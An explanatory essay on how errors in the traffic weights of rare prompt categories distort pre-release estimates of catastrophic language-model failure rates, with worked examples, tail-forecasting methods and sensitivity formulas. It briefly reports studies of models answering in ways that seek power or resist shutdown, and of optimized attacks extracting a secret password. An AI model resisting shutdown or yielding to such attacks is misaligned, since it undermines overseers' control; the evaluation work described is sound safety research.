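# How small errors in the weights of rare prompt categories change estimates of catastrophic AI behavior

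## How a failure rate is built up from prompt categories

Before a company releases a large language model, its staff usually try to estimate how often the model will do harm in ordinary use. For common kinds of misbehavior, they can run the model on a sample of realistic prompts, grade the responses, and divide the number of bad responses by the number of prompts. Catastrophic behavior, such as giving workable instructions for a chemical weapon, is much harder to count. It ought to be so rare that a sample of any practical size will probably contain none of it, but a popular model answers so many prompts that even a tiny rate can add up to real failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day.

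Evaluators can estimate a failure rate by sorting prompts into categories, measuring the failure rate in each, and averaging those rates weighted by each category's share of traffic. This lets them concentrate their tests on the dangerous categories. But the average depends on the shares, and a rare category's share is hard to measure because it may be one prompt in ten thousand or fewer. The question is how much an error in that share changes the estimate of catastrophic failures.

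### Why random sampling runs out

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes a careful version of plain counting. The OpenAI researchers took conversations that users had held with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next response. They drew the conversations uniformly at random, so the share of bad responses in the sample directly estimates the share in deployment. They acknowledge that this method fails for the rarest events, because a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

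The expected number of failures in a random sample is the sample size times the failure probability. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this relation in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to explain why direct sampling becomes unreliable for rare events. Here it gives 0.1 expected failures, so the chance that the simulation of a million conversations contains even one is a little under 10%. If it contains none, the developer cannot distinguish this model from one that never fails. If it contains one, the developer overestimates the failure rate by a factor of ten. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would require about 30 million conversations. An estimate with a standard error of 10% would require about a hundred failures, and therefore about a billion conversations.

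Real studies reach this limit well before one in ten million. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post about the same work, that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. When Williams and colleagues tested for new kinds of misbehavior in about 700,000 sampled items, they could draw a conclusion only about kinds that occur at least once in roughly 35,000 items. This is partly because they assumed their audit would reliably catch a new kind only after it had appeared ten times.

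Developers can find failures more readily by collecting prompts that have caused trouble before, or by hiring people to attack the model (a practice known as red teaming). These tests produce many more bad responses per thousand prompts, but they don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI built one such set around cases that its existing models handled poorly. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model it released that September, the company warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It adds a similar warning to its tests for users under 18. Eshra and colleagues point out that red teaming shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable those failures are under any independently chosen distribution of prompts.

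For tail risks, Williams and colleagues therefore suggest that future versions of their method combine the two approaches by sampling more heavily from conversations in which misbehavior is more likely, then correcting for the resulting bias. They mention this technique, called stratified sampling, as a possible extension but do not carry it out. The correction requires an estimate of how common these conversations really are, which can't be obtained by testing the model on them.

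### The weighted average

A prompt category is one of several non-overlapping groups into which an evaluator sorts all the prompts a model will receive in deployment. The groups must cover everything, so there is normally a large remainder group of ordinary prompts. (Williams and colleagues use "category" for a type of bad output, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. A prompt category sorts the inputs.) The weight of a category, w, is its share of deployment prompts, and all the weights sum to 1. The category failure rate is the probability that one response to a random prompt from the category shows the catastrophic behavior. Numbering the categories and writing wₖ and pₖ for the weight and failure rate of category k, the aggregate rate p is

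p = Σ wₖpₖ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The aggregate rate is the probability that a single response to a random deployment prompt is a catastrophic failure. The formula is exact and requires no assumptions about how the model works. If the weights and the category rates are right, the aggregate rate is right, regardless of how many tests the evaluator ran in each category.

The same formula is routinely used for other kinds of software. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, apply it to deployed classifiers, where errors are rare and checking each decision by hand is expensive. They divide the data into disjoint groups, estimate the error rate in each, and average the rates, weighted by group size. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, includes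 methods that group test cases by a risk score, sample at random within each group, and estimate the operational failure rate with the standard stratified estimator.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro allocate their checks in proportion to the weights, because the theoretically best allocation depends on how variable each group is, which nobody knows without labels. Under that rule, a category with a weight of 0.01% gets one check out of 10,000. They also merge very small groups into neighboring ones for stability. Both choices are reasonable for their datasets, in which between 0.44% and about 19% of decisions were wrong. Applied to catastrophic behavior, these choices would leave the most dangerous category almost untested or merge it into a safer one. An evaluator worried about such a category has to test it far more than in proportion to its share of traffic, and use the weight only when averaging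 the results.

In each term, the category failure rate pₖ describes the model, so an evaluator can measure it by running the model more often or sampling more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples harmful responses from deliberately unsafe versions of a model, then corrects the result to estimate the original model's failure rate. For a given prompt, this matches brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts computation toward partial responses that seem to be heading for the rare event. Such techniques make pₖ easier to estimate, but they don't help estimate the weight wₖ, which describes the users.

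A failure rate therefore always describes a model on a particular mix of prompts. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from an artificial distribution so that they can compare models on equal terms, and they tell readers not to take the resulting probabilities as estimates of how common a behavior is in deployment. Williams and colleagues likewise limit their forecasts to the traffic they sampled. They also point out that if a new model can do things its predecessor could not, people may send it prompts that the old conversations do not adequately represent, and reweighting those conversations cannot fix this. In the extreme case, a category of such prompts has a weight of zero in the old data and drops out of the sum.

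### Rarity, failure rate and spread

Whether a prompt category is rare is a separate question from whether it is dangerous, and a category can be dangerous in two different senses. People often confuse these three properties.

The weight says only how common the category is. Questions about medieval heraldry are rare and, as far as anyone knows, harmless.

A category's failure rate averages over both the prompts that might arrive and the responses the model might give to each. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) divides research by which of the two varies. Some methods fix the prompt and vary the response, while others vary the prompt and make the response deterministic. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled response to it shows the behavior. One can estimate this by sending the same prompt many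 times and counting how often the behavior appears. The category failure rate is the mean of the elicitation probabilities of the category's prompts.

Two categories can have the same mean elicitation probability but differ in how the probabilities are spread across prompts. Suppose that in an even category every prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, while in an uneven category one prompt in every thousand produces the behavior every time and the other 999 never do. Both have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, so 100,000 random prompts from either will yield about 100 failures. They differ on two other measures that Jones and colleagues define. Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among all the prompts in a deployment. It is 0.001 in the even category and 1 in the uneven one once a bad prompt has arrived. Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation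 probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one half, it is zero in the even category and 0.1% in the uneven one. The difference matters a lot to someone who wants to cause harm, because a single bad prompt in the uneven category, once found, works every time and can be passed on to others.

The weighted average uses only each category's weight and failure rate, not the spread. Forecasts of the worst prompts depend on the spread, especially on how quickly prompts become rarer as they become more dangerous, so an error in a weight affects these forecasts differently.

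### Example A

A simple case with two categories shows the size of the numbers. The rates are invented for illustration; nobody has measured them for a real model. Ordinary prompts lead to a catastrophic failure once in a billion responses. One rare category leads to one once in a thousand. The rate ratio R, which is the rare category's failure rate divided by the average rate of all other prompts, is therefore one million. Let the rare category have a weight of 0.01%, or one prompt in ten thousand. Then

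p = 0.9999 × 0.000000001 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000000101

or about 1.01 × 10⁻⁷. Over a billion prompts the total breaks down as follows.

| | Weight | Failure rate | Prompts | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 99.99% | 1 in 1 billion | 999,900,000 | about 1 |
| Rare category | 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| All prompts | 100% | about 1 in 9.9 million | 1,000,000,000 | about 101 |

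If nobody sent prompts from the rare category, the same billion prompts would yield one expected failure. The rare category also raises the chance of at least one failure, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk (a different quantity from the aggregate rate p). For n prompts drawn independently, with one response to each, this risk equals 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 10 million prompts, it is about 64% with the rare category and about 1% without it.

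The aggregate rate in Example A is close to the one in ten million that Williams and colleagues used for their warning, so a uniform sample of a million prompts would work just as poorly here. It would contain about 100 prompts from the rare category and most likely no failures. Suppose the evaluator instead runs 100,000 of the million tests on the rare category and 900,000 on ordinary prompts. The rare category should then produce about 100 failures, enough to estimate its rate to within roughly 10%. Dividing 100 failures by a million tests would give a rate of 1 in 10,000, nearly a thousand times too high, because the sample contains a thousand times too many prompts from the rare category. Multiplying the category's measured rate of 1 in 1,000 by its weight of 0.01% corrects this and gives a contribution of 1 in 10 million.

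The procedure is less informative about the ordinary prompts. The evaluator will almost certainly see no failures in 900,000 of them, and by the usual rule of thumb that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate up to about 3.3 in a million. This upper limit is about 33 times the aggregate rate in the example. The one-in-a-billion figure is an assumption in Example A, and a developer would have to support it by other means, such as estimating very small elicitation probabilities or forecasting from the tail.

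### Percentage points and relative error

The remaining ingredient is the category's true weight, 0.01%. Suppose an evaluator estimates it at 0.1%. The percentage-point error is the difference between the estimate and the true weight, 0.09 percentage points. The relative error is that difference divided by the true weight, 900%, so the estimate is ten times the true weight. The percentage-point error sounds negligible, and it would be for a category that held 30% of traffic, since 0.09 points is only 0.3% of 30%.

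Safety reports already mix absolute and relative scales. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise to 0.07% of responses, from the previous model's 0.05%. It called this a 40% increase, but judged that the change did not materially alter the model's risk because the absolute rate remained low. Readers can follow that reasoning because the card gives both rates. The two scales are easier to confuse when describing an error in a weight. If the rare category's true weight is 0.01% and someone says the estimate is too high by "a tenth of a percent", the estimate could be either 0.11% or 0.01001%.

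## When a rare category supplies most of the failures

In Example A, one prompt in ten thousand belongs to the rare category, yet that category produces about 100 of the 101 expected failures. A category's risk share, s, expresses this as a fraction. For category j, it is the category's term in the weighted average divided by the whole average:

s = wⱼpⱼ / p

In Example A, the risk share is 0.0001 × 0.001 / 0.000000101, or about 99%. The risk share is also the probability that a given catastrophic failure came from category j.

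### The break-even weight

With one rare category of weight w and everything else in a single ordinary group, dividing through by the ordinary failure rate leaves only the weight and the rate ratio R:

s = wR / (wR + 1 − w)

The formula is easier to remember in odds form, as Bayes' theorem: s/(1 − s) = R × w/(1 − w). Multiplying the odds that a random prompt belongs to the rare category by R gives the odds that a random failure came from it. In Example A, this turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into about 100 to 1.

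The break-even weight is the weight at which the rare category supplies exactly half of the expected failures. Setting s to one half gives wR = 1 − w, and therefore

w = 1/(1 + R)

When R is large, the break-even weight is almost 1/R. A category that is twice as dangerous as the rest must make up a third of traffic to supply half of the failures. With Example A's rate ratio of one million, the break-even weight is about one in a million, and the category's actual weight is about a hundred times that. The next table keeps Example A's failure rates and varies the weight.

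| Weight of the rare category | Failures per billion prompts, rare | Failures per billion prompts, ordinary | Risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | about 1 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | about 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 1 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1 | 99.9% |

Most of the change in the risk share happens within a factor of ten on either side of the break-even weight. Above that range, the share can hardly rise further, but the number of failures keeps growing with the weight.

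The break-even weight depends only on how the model responds, so an evaluator can calculate it before knowing anything about the traffic. The evaluator then has to decide whether the category's actual weight is likely to exceed the break-even weight, and a rough estimate is often enough for that.

The ordinary failure rate, which is the denominator of R, may be harder to estimate. The evaluator in Example A who saw no failures in 900,000 ordinary prompts could rule out only rates above about 3.3 in a million. With a rare-category rate of 1 in 1,000, R is therefore at least 300 and the break-even weight is at most 0.33%. The rare category's weight of 0.01% is well below that limit, so these tests alone can't show whether the category supplies most of the failures or very few.

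### Comparing tails when the maximum is 1

The risk share is based on average failure rates, so it doesn't reflect how elicitation probabilities are spread within a category. Comparing categories by their most dangerous prompts requires measuring how heavy the tail of each category's distribution is.

Statisticians call a tail heavy when extreme values become rare only slowly, as with insurance losses or flood heights. This idea does not transfer directly to probabilities. An elicitation probability q can't exceed 1, so the tail of every category stops at the same point or before it, and by the usual definition none of them is heavy. Jones and colleagues get around this by converting each elicitation probability to an elicitation score,

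ψ = −log(−log q)

where both logarithms are natural. The score has no upper limit. An elicitation probability of one in a billion has a score of about −3.0, one in a million −2.6, 1% −1.5, 50% 0.4, and 99% 4.6. Near the top, every tenfold reduction in the model's remaining chance of behaving safely adds about 2.3 to the score, so going from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as going from 99.9% to 99.99%.

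Their forecasting method assumes that the upper tail of the scores is exponential. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. Then, for high scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. A plot of log S against the score is a straight line in this region. The tail slope is the steepness of that line, −a. With a slope of 8, the share of prompts above a given score falls by a factor of about 3,000 for each additional unit of score. With a slope of 2, it falls by a factor of about 7. A smaller slope therefore means a heavier tail.

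The line also gives the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, Q(n). By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print log n − b in the last step, but this is a sign error because it doesn't follow from their previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the same method and gives the formula with the correct sign.

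Converting back to probabilities gives a power law: −log q for the top one-in-n prompt is proportional to n raised to the power −1/λ, where λ is the tail slope. Halving −log q raises an elicitation probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. This halving takes four times as many prompts if the slope is 2, and 256 times as many if it is 8.

The theoretical argument for a straight line is suggestive at best. In extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the distribution of the largest of many independent draws approaches one of three types under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel type, which has an exponential upper tail. They base this on an analogy with the scaling laws of language model training, which they present as intuition. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that some distributions of the Gumbel type, including the normal distribution,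 have tails that are not straight lines on this plot. So whether a line fits well enough to extrapolate is mainly an empirical question.

### How well the forecasts work

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 topics, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts intended to draw the information out of another model. They then split the prompts into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in each evaluation set and used it to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the deployment. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

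In most of these tests, the researchers chose one specific harmful answer for each topic and read its probability directly from the model instead of sampling responses. This takes a single pass, which made it practical to score so many prompts, but it misses every other wording of the same answer.

They compared the method with a simpler log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores and extrapolates. The next table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

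| Quantity forecast in the misuse tests | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 evaluation prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For worst-query risk, an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that percentage covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

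The gap between the two methods is widest for behavior frequency, because a moderate error in the highest scores becomes a very large error in the number of prompts that pass a fixed threshold. The baseline tended to put the extreme scores too low. It underestimated the worst-query risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the fit to the ten highest scores. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that the second figure is below half because the standard way of assigning a rarity to each of the top scores tends to treat them as slightly less rare than they are, which makes the fitted tail slope too small on average. A forecast from ten points therefore tends to be too high, even when the tail is exactly exponential.

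Errors were smaller in tests closer to ordinary use. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities by sampling 100 or 500 responses per prompt, and their worst-query forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. They excluded topics on which any of the first 100 prompts succeeded at least half of the time, since a developer doesn't need to forecast a failure that has already appeared. In another test, they gave a model about 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions that a business writes for its chatbot) and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power or resisting shutdown. The average error was 0.06, against 0.12 for the baseline. But the elicitation probabilities were much higher in this test than in the misuse tests, which leaves less room for errors of several orders of magnitude. The researchers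 also caution that such answers may not reflect what a model does on open-ended prompts.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* supports the method's starting point by showing that many harmful requests that safety-trained models refuse at first get a harmful answer at least once in thousands of attempts. It also uses estimated elicitation probabilities on an evaluation set to predict average and worst-case harm on unseen requests. But it finds that harmless-looking rewrites of a request can shift its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so how users phrase a request could matter as much as its topic.

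Jones and colleagues state that all their forecasts assume evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They did not study shifts between the two, and they suggest building evaluation sets from past usage or small beta tests. They also warn that even without a shift, an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. This problem was unlikely to arise in their misuse tests, because all the prompts in each test came from a single instruction about a single topic. Each test therefore covered roughly one prompt category, whereas real traffic mixes many.

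### Example B

Example B has two prompt categories with different tails. The numbers are invented, as in Example A. Ordinary prompts have a tail slope of 8. A rare category, again with a weight of 0.01%, has a slope of 2. Both tails start at a score of −3, an elicitation probability of about 2 in a billion, and no prompt scores lower. The share of each group above a score ψ is then

ordinary: e^(−8(ψ + 3))

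rare: e^(−2(ψ + 3))

Most prompts in the rare category look harmless, and half have an elicitation probability below one in a million. The two groups differ in how quickly prompts become rarer as elicitation probability rises.

These formulas also confirm the correction to the printed equation. For ordinary prompts, a is −8 and b is −24, so one prompt in 10,000 scores above about −1.85, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 0.0017. The printed equation would give a score of 4.15 and a probability of 0.98.

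Behavior frequency adds up across categories in the same way as the aggregate rate. The share of all deployment prompts above a given score is the weighted sum

S(ψ) = 0.9999 × e^(−8(ψ + 3)) + 0.0001 × e^(−2(ψ + 3))

At low scores, the first term is much larger because there are 9,999 times as many ordinary prompts, but it shrinks much faster as the score rises. The two terms are equal when e^(6(ψ + 3)) = 9,999, at a score of about −1.46, or an elicitation probability of about 0.013. Above this crossover, most prompts come from the rare category. Only about one deployment prompt in 108,000 scores that high.

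The rate ratio R therefore depends on what counts as a failure. If a prompt counts as a failure when its elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, then R is the share of rare-category prompts above the threshold divided by the share of ordinary prompts above it, which is e^(6(ψ + 3)). Each one-unit increase in the score ψ multiplies R by about 400 and divides the break-even weight by about the same factor.

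| Threshold for elicitation probability | Prompts above it | Rate ratio R | Break-even weight | Rare category's share of the prompts above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 4,800 | 600 | 0.17% | 6% |
| 0.013 | 1 in 108,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 740,000 | 440,000 | 1 in 440,000 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 8.4 million | 590 million | 1 in 590 million | over 99.99% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the rare category would supply half of the dangerous prompts even if only one prompt in 590 million belonged to it. This figure relies on extending the exponential assumption far beyond any data. The ordinary tail would have to stay exponential out to a level that about two prompts in a trillion reach, and nobody could check that by testing.

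When risk is measured by the same model's average failure rate, the rare category supplies only about 25% of it. For a tail that starts at −3 and has a whole-number slope λ, the mean elicitation probability is very nearly λ!/e^(3λ). That is about 1.5 in a million for ordinary prompts and 5,000 in a million for the rare category, so R is about 3,300. The break-even weight is then 0.03%, which is above the rare category's actual weight of 0.01%.

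In Example B, the rare category supplies a quarter of the expected failures but nearly all of the prompts that elicit a failure more than half the time. About 90% of the ordinary group's expected failures come from prompts with an elicitation probability below 1%. There are enough of these prompts that together they produce more expected failures than the rare category. Calling a category the main source of risk is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean that the category supplies most of the expected harmful responses or most of the prompts that reliably elicit them.

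### How a sample hides the heavier tail

An evaluator who draws 10,000 prompts at random from the deployment in Example B will get one from the rare category on average, and none in 37% of evaluations. Even when a rare prompt appears, it will probably have an unremarkable score. The highest-scoring prompt is a rare one in only about 9% of evaluations. In roughly five evaluations out of six, ordinary prompts have all ten of the highest scores, which are the scores Jones and colleagues use to fit their line.

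A line fitted to those ten points will have a slope near 8, apart from sampling noise. It will fit the data well, but the plot will not show that the line stops being valid a little beyond the last point. The next table compares the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds under the ordinary tail alone and under the full mixture.

| Number of prompts, n | Level from the ordinary tail alone | Level in the full mixture | Chance that the top prompt is a rare one |
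|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0019 | 9% |
| 1 million | 0.028 | 0.14 | 92% |
| 100 million | 0.13 | 0.82 | over 99.99% |
| 1 billion | 0.22 | 0.94 | over 99.99% |

At the size of the evaluation, the two columns are almost identical. At a billion prompts, a developer forecasting from the ordinary tail would expect the worst prompt to produce the behavior about one time in five, but it actually does so 19 times in 20. The error in behavior frequency is far larger. About two prompts in a trillion exceed a threshold of 0.5 under the ordinary tail alone, compared with one in 8.4 million under the mixture, which is about 60,000 times as many.

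Haxholli and Lorenzi (2023), in *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions*, describe the same problem in the prediction errors of machine learning models. They imagine a quantity drawn half of the time from a normal distribution with a large mean and half of the time from a distribution whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean. In a limited sample, no draw from the second may exceed the draws from the first. The largest values in the sample then look normally distributed, although the heavy tail determines the true extremes. The heavy-tailed component in their example isn't rare, but the normal component hides it because its values are typically larger. In Example B, both tails start at the same score, and the ordinary prompts hide the rare ones because there are so many more of them.

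In Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis, when the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of prompt that the deployment contains, the forecast error includes an extra term, the occupancy term, which always pushes the forecast down. They demonstrated this with a language model that had to keep a password secret. Attacks that an algorithm had optimized against that model made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The experiment doesn't show how common the problem is, because they designed it to make the forecast too low.

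Their evidence from real users is harder to interpret. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each by the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. Either a hidden rare category or a single group of prompts whose tail gradually flattens would produce this pattern, and Schwarzer and Niekum list both as possible causes. Beginning a response with an offensive word is also far less serious than catastrophic behavior. Still, the result shows that a method that tends to forecast slightly high on exactly exponential tails can forecast consistently low on prompts from real users.

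They conclude that if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method can predict the rare scores from the common prompts alone. They respond by fine-tuning the model to make its tail easier to extrapolate. An evaluator who has to assess a model as it stands needs data from the rare category.

### How many rare prompts it takes

Given enough prompts, the category with the heaviest tail dominates the extremes. Extreme value theory measures how heavy a tail is with a number called the shape parameter. A mixture of finitely many distributions has the largest shape parameter among its components, provided that this is positive. The weights don't affect this result, as long as none is zero. Haxholli and Lorenzi give a proof of this known theorem.

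Exponential tails have a shape parameter of zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to the elicitation scores ψ themselves, but it does apply to e^ψ, which equals 1/(−log q). On that scale, an exponential tail with slope λ becomes a power law with a shape parameter of 1/λ. The two components in Example B have shape parameters of 1/8 and 1/2. The mixture's shape parameter is the larger of the two, 1/2, which corresponds to a slope of 2 on the score scale.

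This result holds in the limit, and an evaluator needs to know how large a sample must be before it takes effect. Panov and Morozova (2021), in *Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity*, answer this for mixtures in which the common component has a Weibull tail, which falls off roughly like exp(−x^τ), and the rare one has a power-law tail, which falls off roughly like x^(−α). If the rare component's weight stays fixed as the sample grows, that component eventually determines how the maximum behaves, as the general theorem implies. They also let the weight shrink as the sample grows, which is closer to an evaluation whose sample contains only a handful of rare prompts.

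Their argument is roughly that the largest of k draws from the common component grows like (log k)^(1/τ), while the largest of N draws from the rare component grows like N^(1/α), so the rare component supplies the overall maximum once N exceeds the order of (log k)^(α/τ). Their Theorem 1 makes this precise, with N as the expected number of rare draws. When N grows clearly more slowly than this boundary, the maximum has the same limiting distribution as it would without the rare component. When N grows clearly faster, the rare component determines the maximum. Exactly on the boundary, the limit can be an unusual distribution with a sudden jump.

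One or two rare draws are therefore too few for their much heavier tail to determine the distribution of the maximum. Panov and Morozova checked this with simulated samples of 1,000 draws, using exponents τ = 1 and α = 1.5, which put the boundary at about 18 expected rare draws, ignoring constant factors. With about 7 expected rare draws per sample, the maxima were consistent with the distribution expected from the common component alone. With about 48, and a high cap on the rare component, they were consistent with the heavy-tailed distribution. When Panov and Morozova fitted the model to a year of hourly returns on BMW shares, they assigned about 5% of the 1,130 positive returns to the heavy component. This gave them nearly 60 observations for estimating its tail, compared with one in a 10,000-prompt evaluation in Example B.

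The theorem does not cover Example B directly. Its common component must have a Weibull-type tail and its rare component a power law. In Example B, both tails are exponential on the score scale, and both become power laws when one exponentiates the scores. But the same comparison of maxima works. The highest score among k ordinary prompts is about (log k)/8 − 3, and the highest among N rare prompts is about (log N)/2 − 3. These are equal when N is the fourth root of k. Since N is also k/10,000, the rare category catches up at about 215,000 prompts, of which about 22 are rare. (This is twice the 108,000 found earlier, because at the crossover each group supplies only half of the prompts above that level.)

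Reaching this point by enlarging the random sample takes many more prompts, and even then the top of the sample is only about equally likely to come from either group. An evaluator would need several million prompts before the ten highest scores came almost entirely from the rare category. Haxholli and Lorenzi recommend estimating the tail of each component separately and then taking the heaviest. They warn that the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so they split each component's data into parts and average the estimates from those parts before comparing components.

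For prompt categories, this means testing the rare category on its own. If its whole tail is exponential, as in Example B, a thousand prompts from the category are enough to estimate its slope to within about 3%. Using only the hundred highest scores raises the error to about 10%, but it is safer if the lower part of the tail might not be straight. Collecting the same thousand prompts by random sampling from deployment would take ten million prompts. Testing the category separately shows the shape of the rare tail but not its height in the mixture, so to forecast deployment the evaluator still has to multiply the rare curve by the category's weight.

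## How the average failure rate responds to an error in one weight

Suppose an evaluator has measured every category's failure rate correctly but has the wrong weight for the rare category. The aggregate rate is a weighted average, so we can calculate the resulting error exactly. The calculation has to include the other categories, because the weights sum to one and an error in one weight means at least one other is also wrong.

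### When one weight changes, the others must too

The weights must sum to 1, so raising wⱼ means lowering at least one other weight. The partial derivative of the aggregate rate with respect to wⱼ omits the effect of lowering the others. It equals pⱼ, because the aggregate rate contains the term wⱼpⱼ and the other weights are held fixed. For example, if all categories have the same nonzero failure rate, changing the mix of prompts doesn't change the aggregate rate, even though the partial derivative is positive.

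An evaluator who raises one weight has to decide which categories lose the traffic. Researchers face the same choice with Bayesian networks, which are probability models built from many linked conditional probabilities, when they vary one probability to see how the model's conclusions respond. The usual solution is to shrink all the others by the same proportion. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) calls this method, proportional covariation, the gold standard. If the weight of category j changes from wⱼ to wⱼ′, every other weight becomes

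wₖ′ = wₖ × (1 − wⱼ′)/(1 − wⱼ)

and the total is 1 again. *A geometric characterisation of sensitivity analysis in monomial models* (2019) compares this rule with two alternatives, and notes that in some simple cases it keeps the new distribution as close as possible to the old one. It also suits prompt categories, because an evaluator who has miscounted questions about weapons has usually learned nothing about the mix of everything else.

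Under this rule, the average failure rate of all other prompts, pᵣₑₛₜ, stays the same, because the mix among them does. The aggregate rate is

p = wⱼpⱼ + (1 − wⱼ)pᵣₑₛₜ

and its derivative is

dp/dwⱼ = pⱼ − pᵣₑₛₜ

Each prompt added to category j displaces an average prompt from elsewhere, so only the difference between their failure rates counts.

The correction barely changes the derivative for the rare category in Example A, since it subtracts one in a billion from one in a thousand. But it reverses the derivative's sign for the ordinary group. Raising the ordinary share from 99.99% to 99.995% halves the rare category's share and cuts the expected failures per billion prompts from 101 to about 51, whereas the naive derivative implies a slight increase.

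The derivative doesn't depend on wⱼ, so the aggregate rate is linear in the weight. The risk share, which is the probability of category j given a failure, is instead a ratio of two linear functions of the weight. *The YODO algorithm* (2023) cites a theorem that conditional probabilities in a Bayesian network have this form under proportional covariation.

### Small relative errors

The derivative measures the change per whole unit of weight, which is awkward for a category that holds one prompt in ten thousand. Elasticity, the percentage change in the estimate for a 1% relative change in the weight, is more convenient. To get it, multiply the derivative by w/p:

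E = w(pⱼ − pᵣₑₛₜ)/p

Here wpⱼ/p is the risk share s. The other prompts supply the remaining 1 − s of the failures, so (1 − w)pᵣₑₛₜ/p = 1 − s. Substituting both gives

E = s − w(1 − s)/(1 − w) = (s − w)/(1 − w)

Subtracting this from 1 leaves (1 − s)/(1 − w), which is pᵣₑₛₜ/p. Therefore

E = 1 − pᵣₑₛₜ/p

A failure rate can't be negative, so the elasticity never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 only if the other prompts never fail. In Example A it is 0.99. Because the aggregate rate is linear in the weight, the elasticity also gives the exact effect of larger errors. In Example A, overestimating the weight by 10% makes the aggregate rate 9.9% too high. If the rare category were a thousand times more dangerous, the error in the aggregate rate would be closer to 10% but could not exceed it.

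The elasticity is negative for a category that is safer than the rest, and it reaches its minimum of −w/(1 − w) when the category never fails. This minimum is between −1 and 0 for a category with less than half of all traffic, but the elasticity for the ordinary group in Example A is about −9,900. Underestimating that group's weight by 0.01%, at 99.98% instead of 99.99%, doubles the weight left over for the rare category and nearly doubles the estimate. So an evaluator should judge the size of an error relative to the rare category's weight, even if the error came from miscounting ordinary prompts.

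### Errors larger than the weight itself

Now let the estimated weight be w + d, where d is the percentage-point error written as a fraction (0.001 for 0.1 points). The aggregate rate changes by d(pⱼ − pᵣₑₛₜ). Dividing by the true rate and replacing the two failure rates with their ratio R gives the factor by which the estimate is wrong:

estimated rate / true rate = 1 + d(R − 1)/(1 + w(R − 1))

This is easier to interpret in the equivalent form

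estimated rate / true rate = (w + d + 1/(R − 1)) / (w + 1/(R − 1))

Ordinary prompts affect the average failure rate as if they added a small amount, 1/(R − 1), to the rare category's weight. In Example A this amount is about one in a million, almost exactly the break-even weight. If the true and estimated weights are both far above it, the estimated failure rate is wrong by nearly the same factor as the weight. If both are far below it, the error in the weight hardly changes the estimate.

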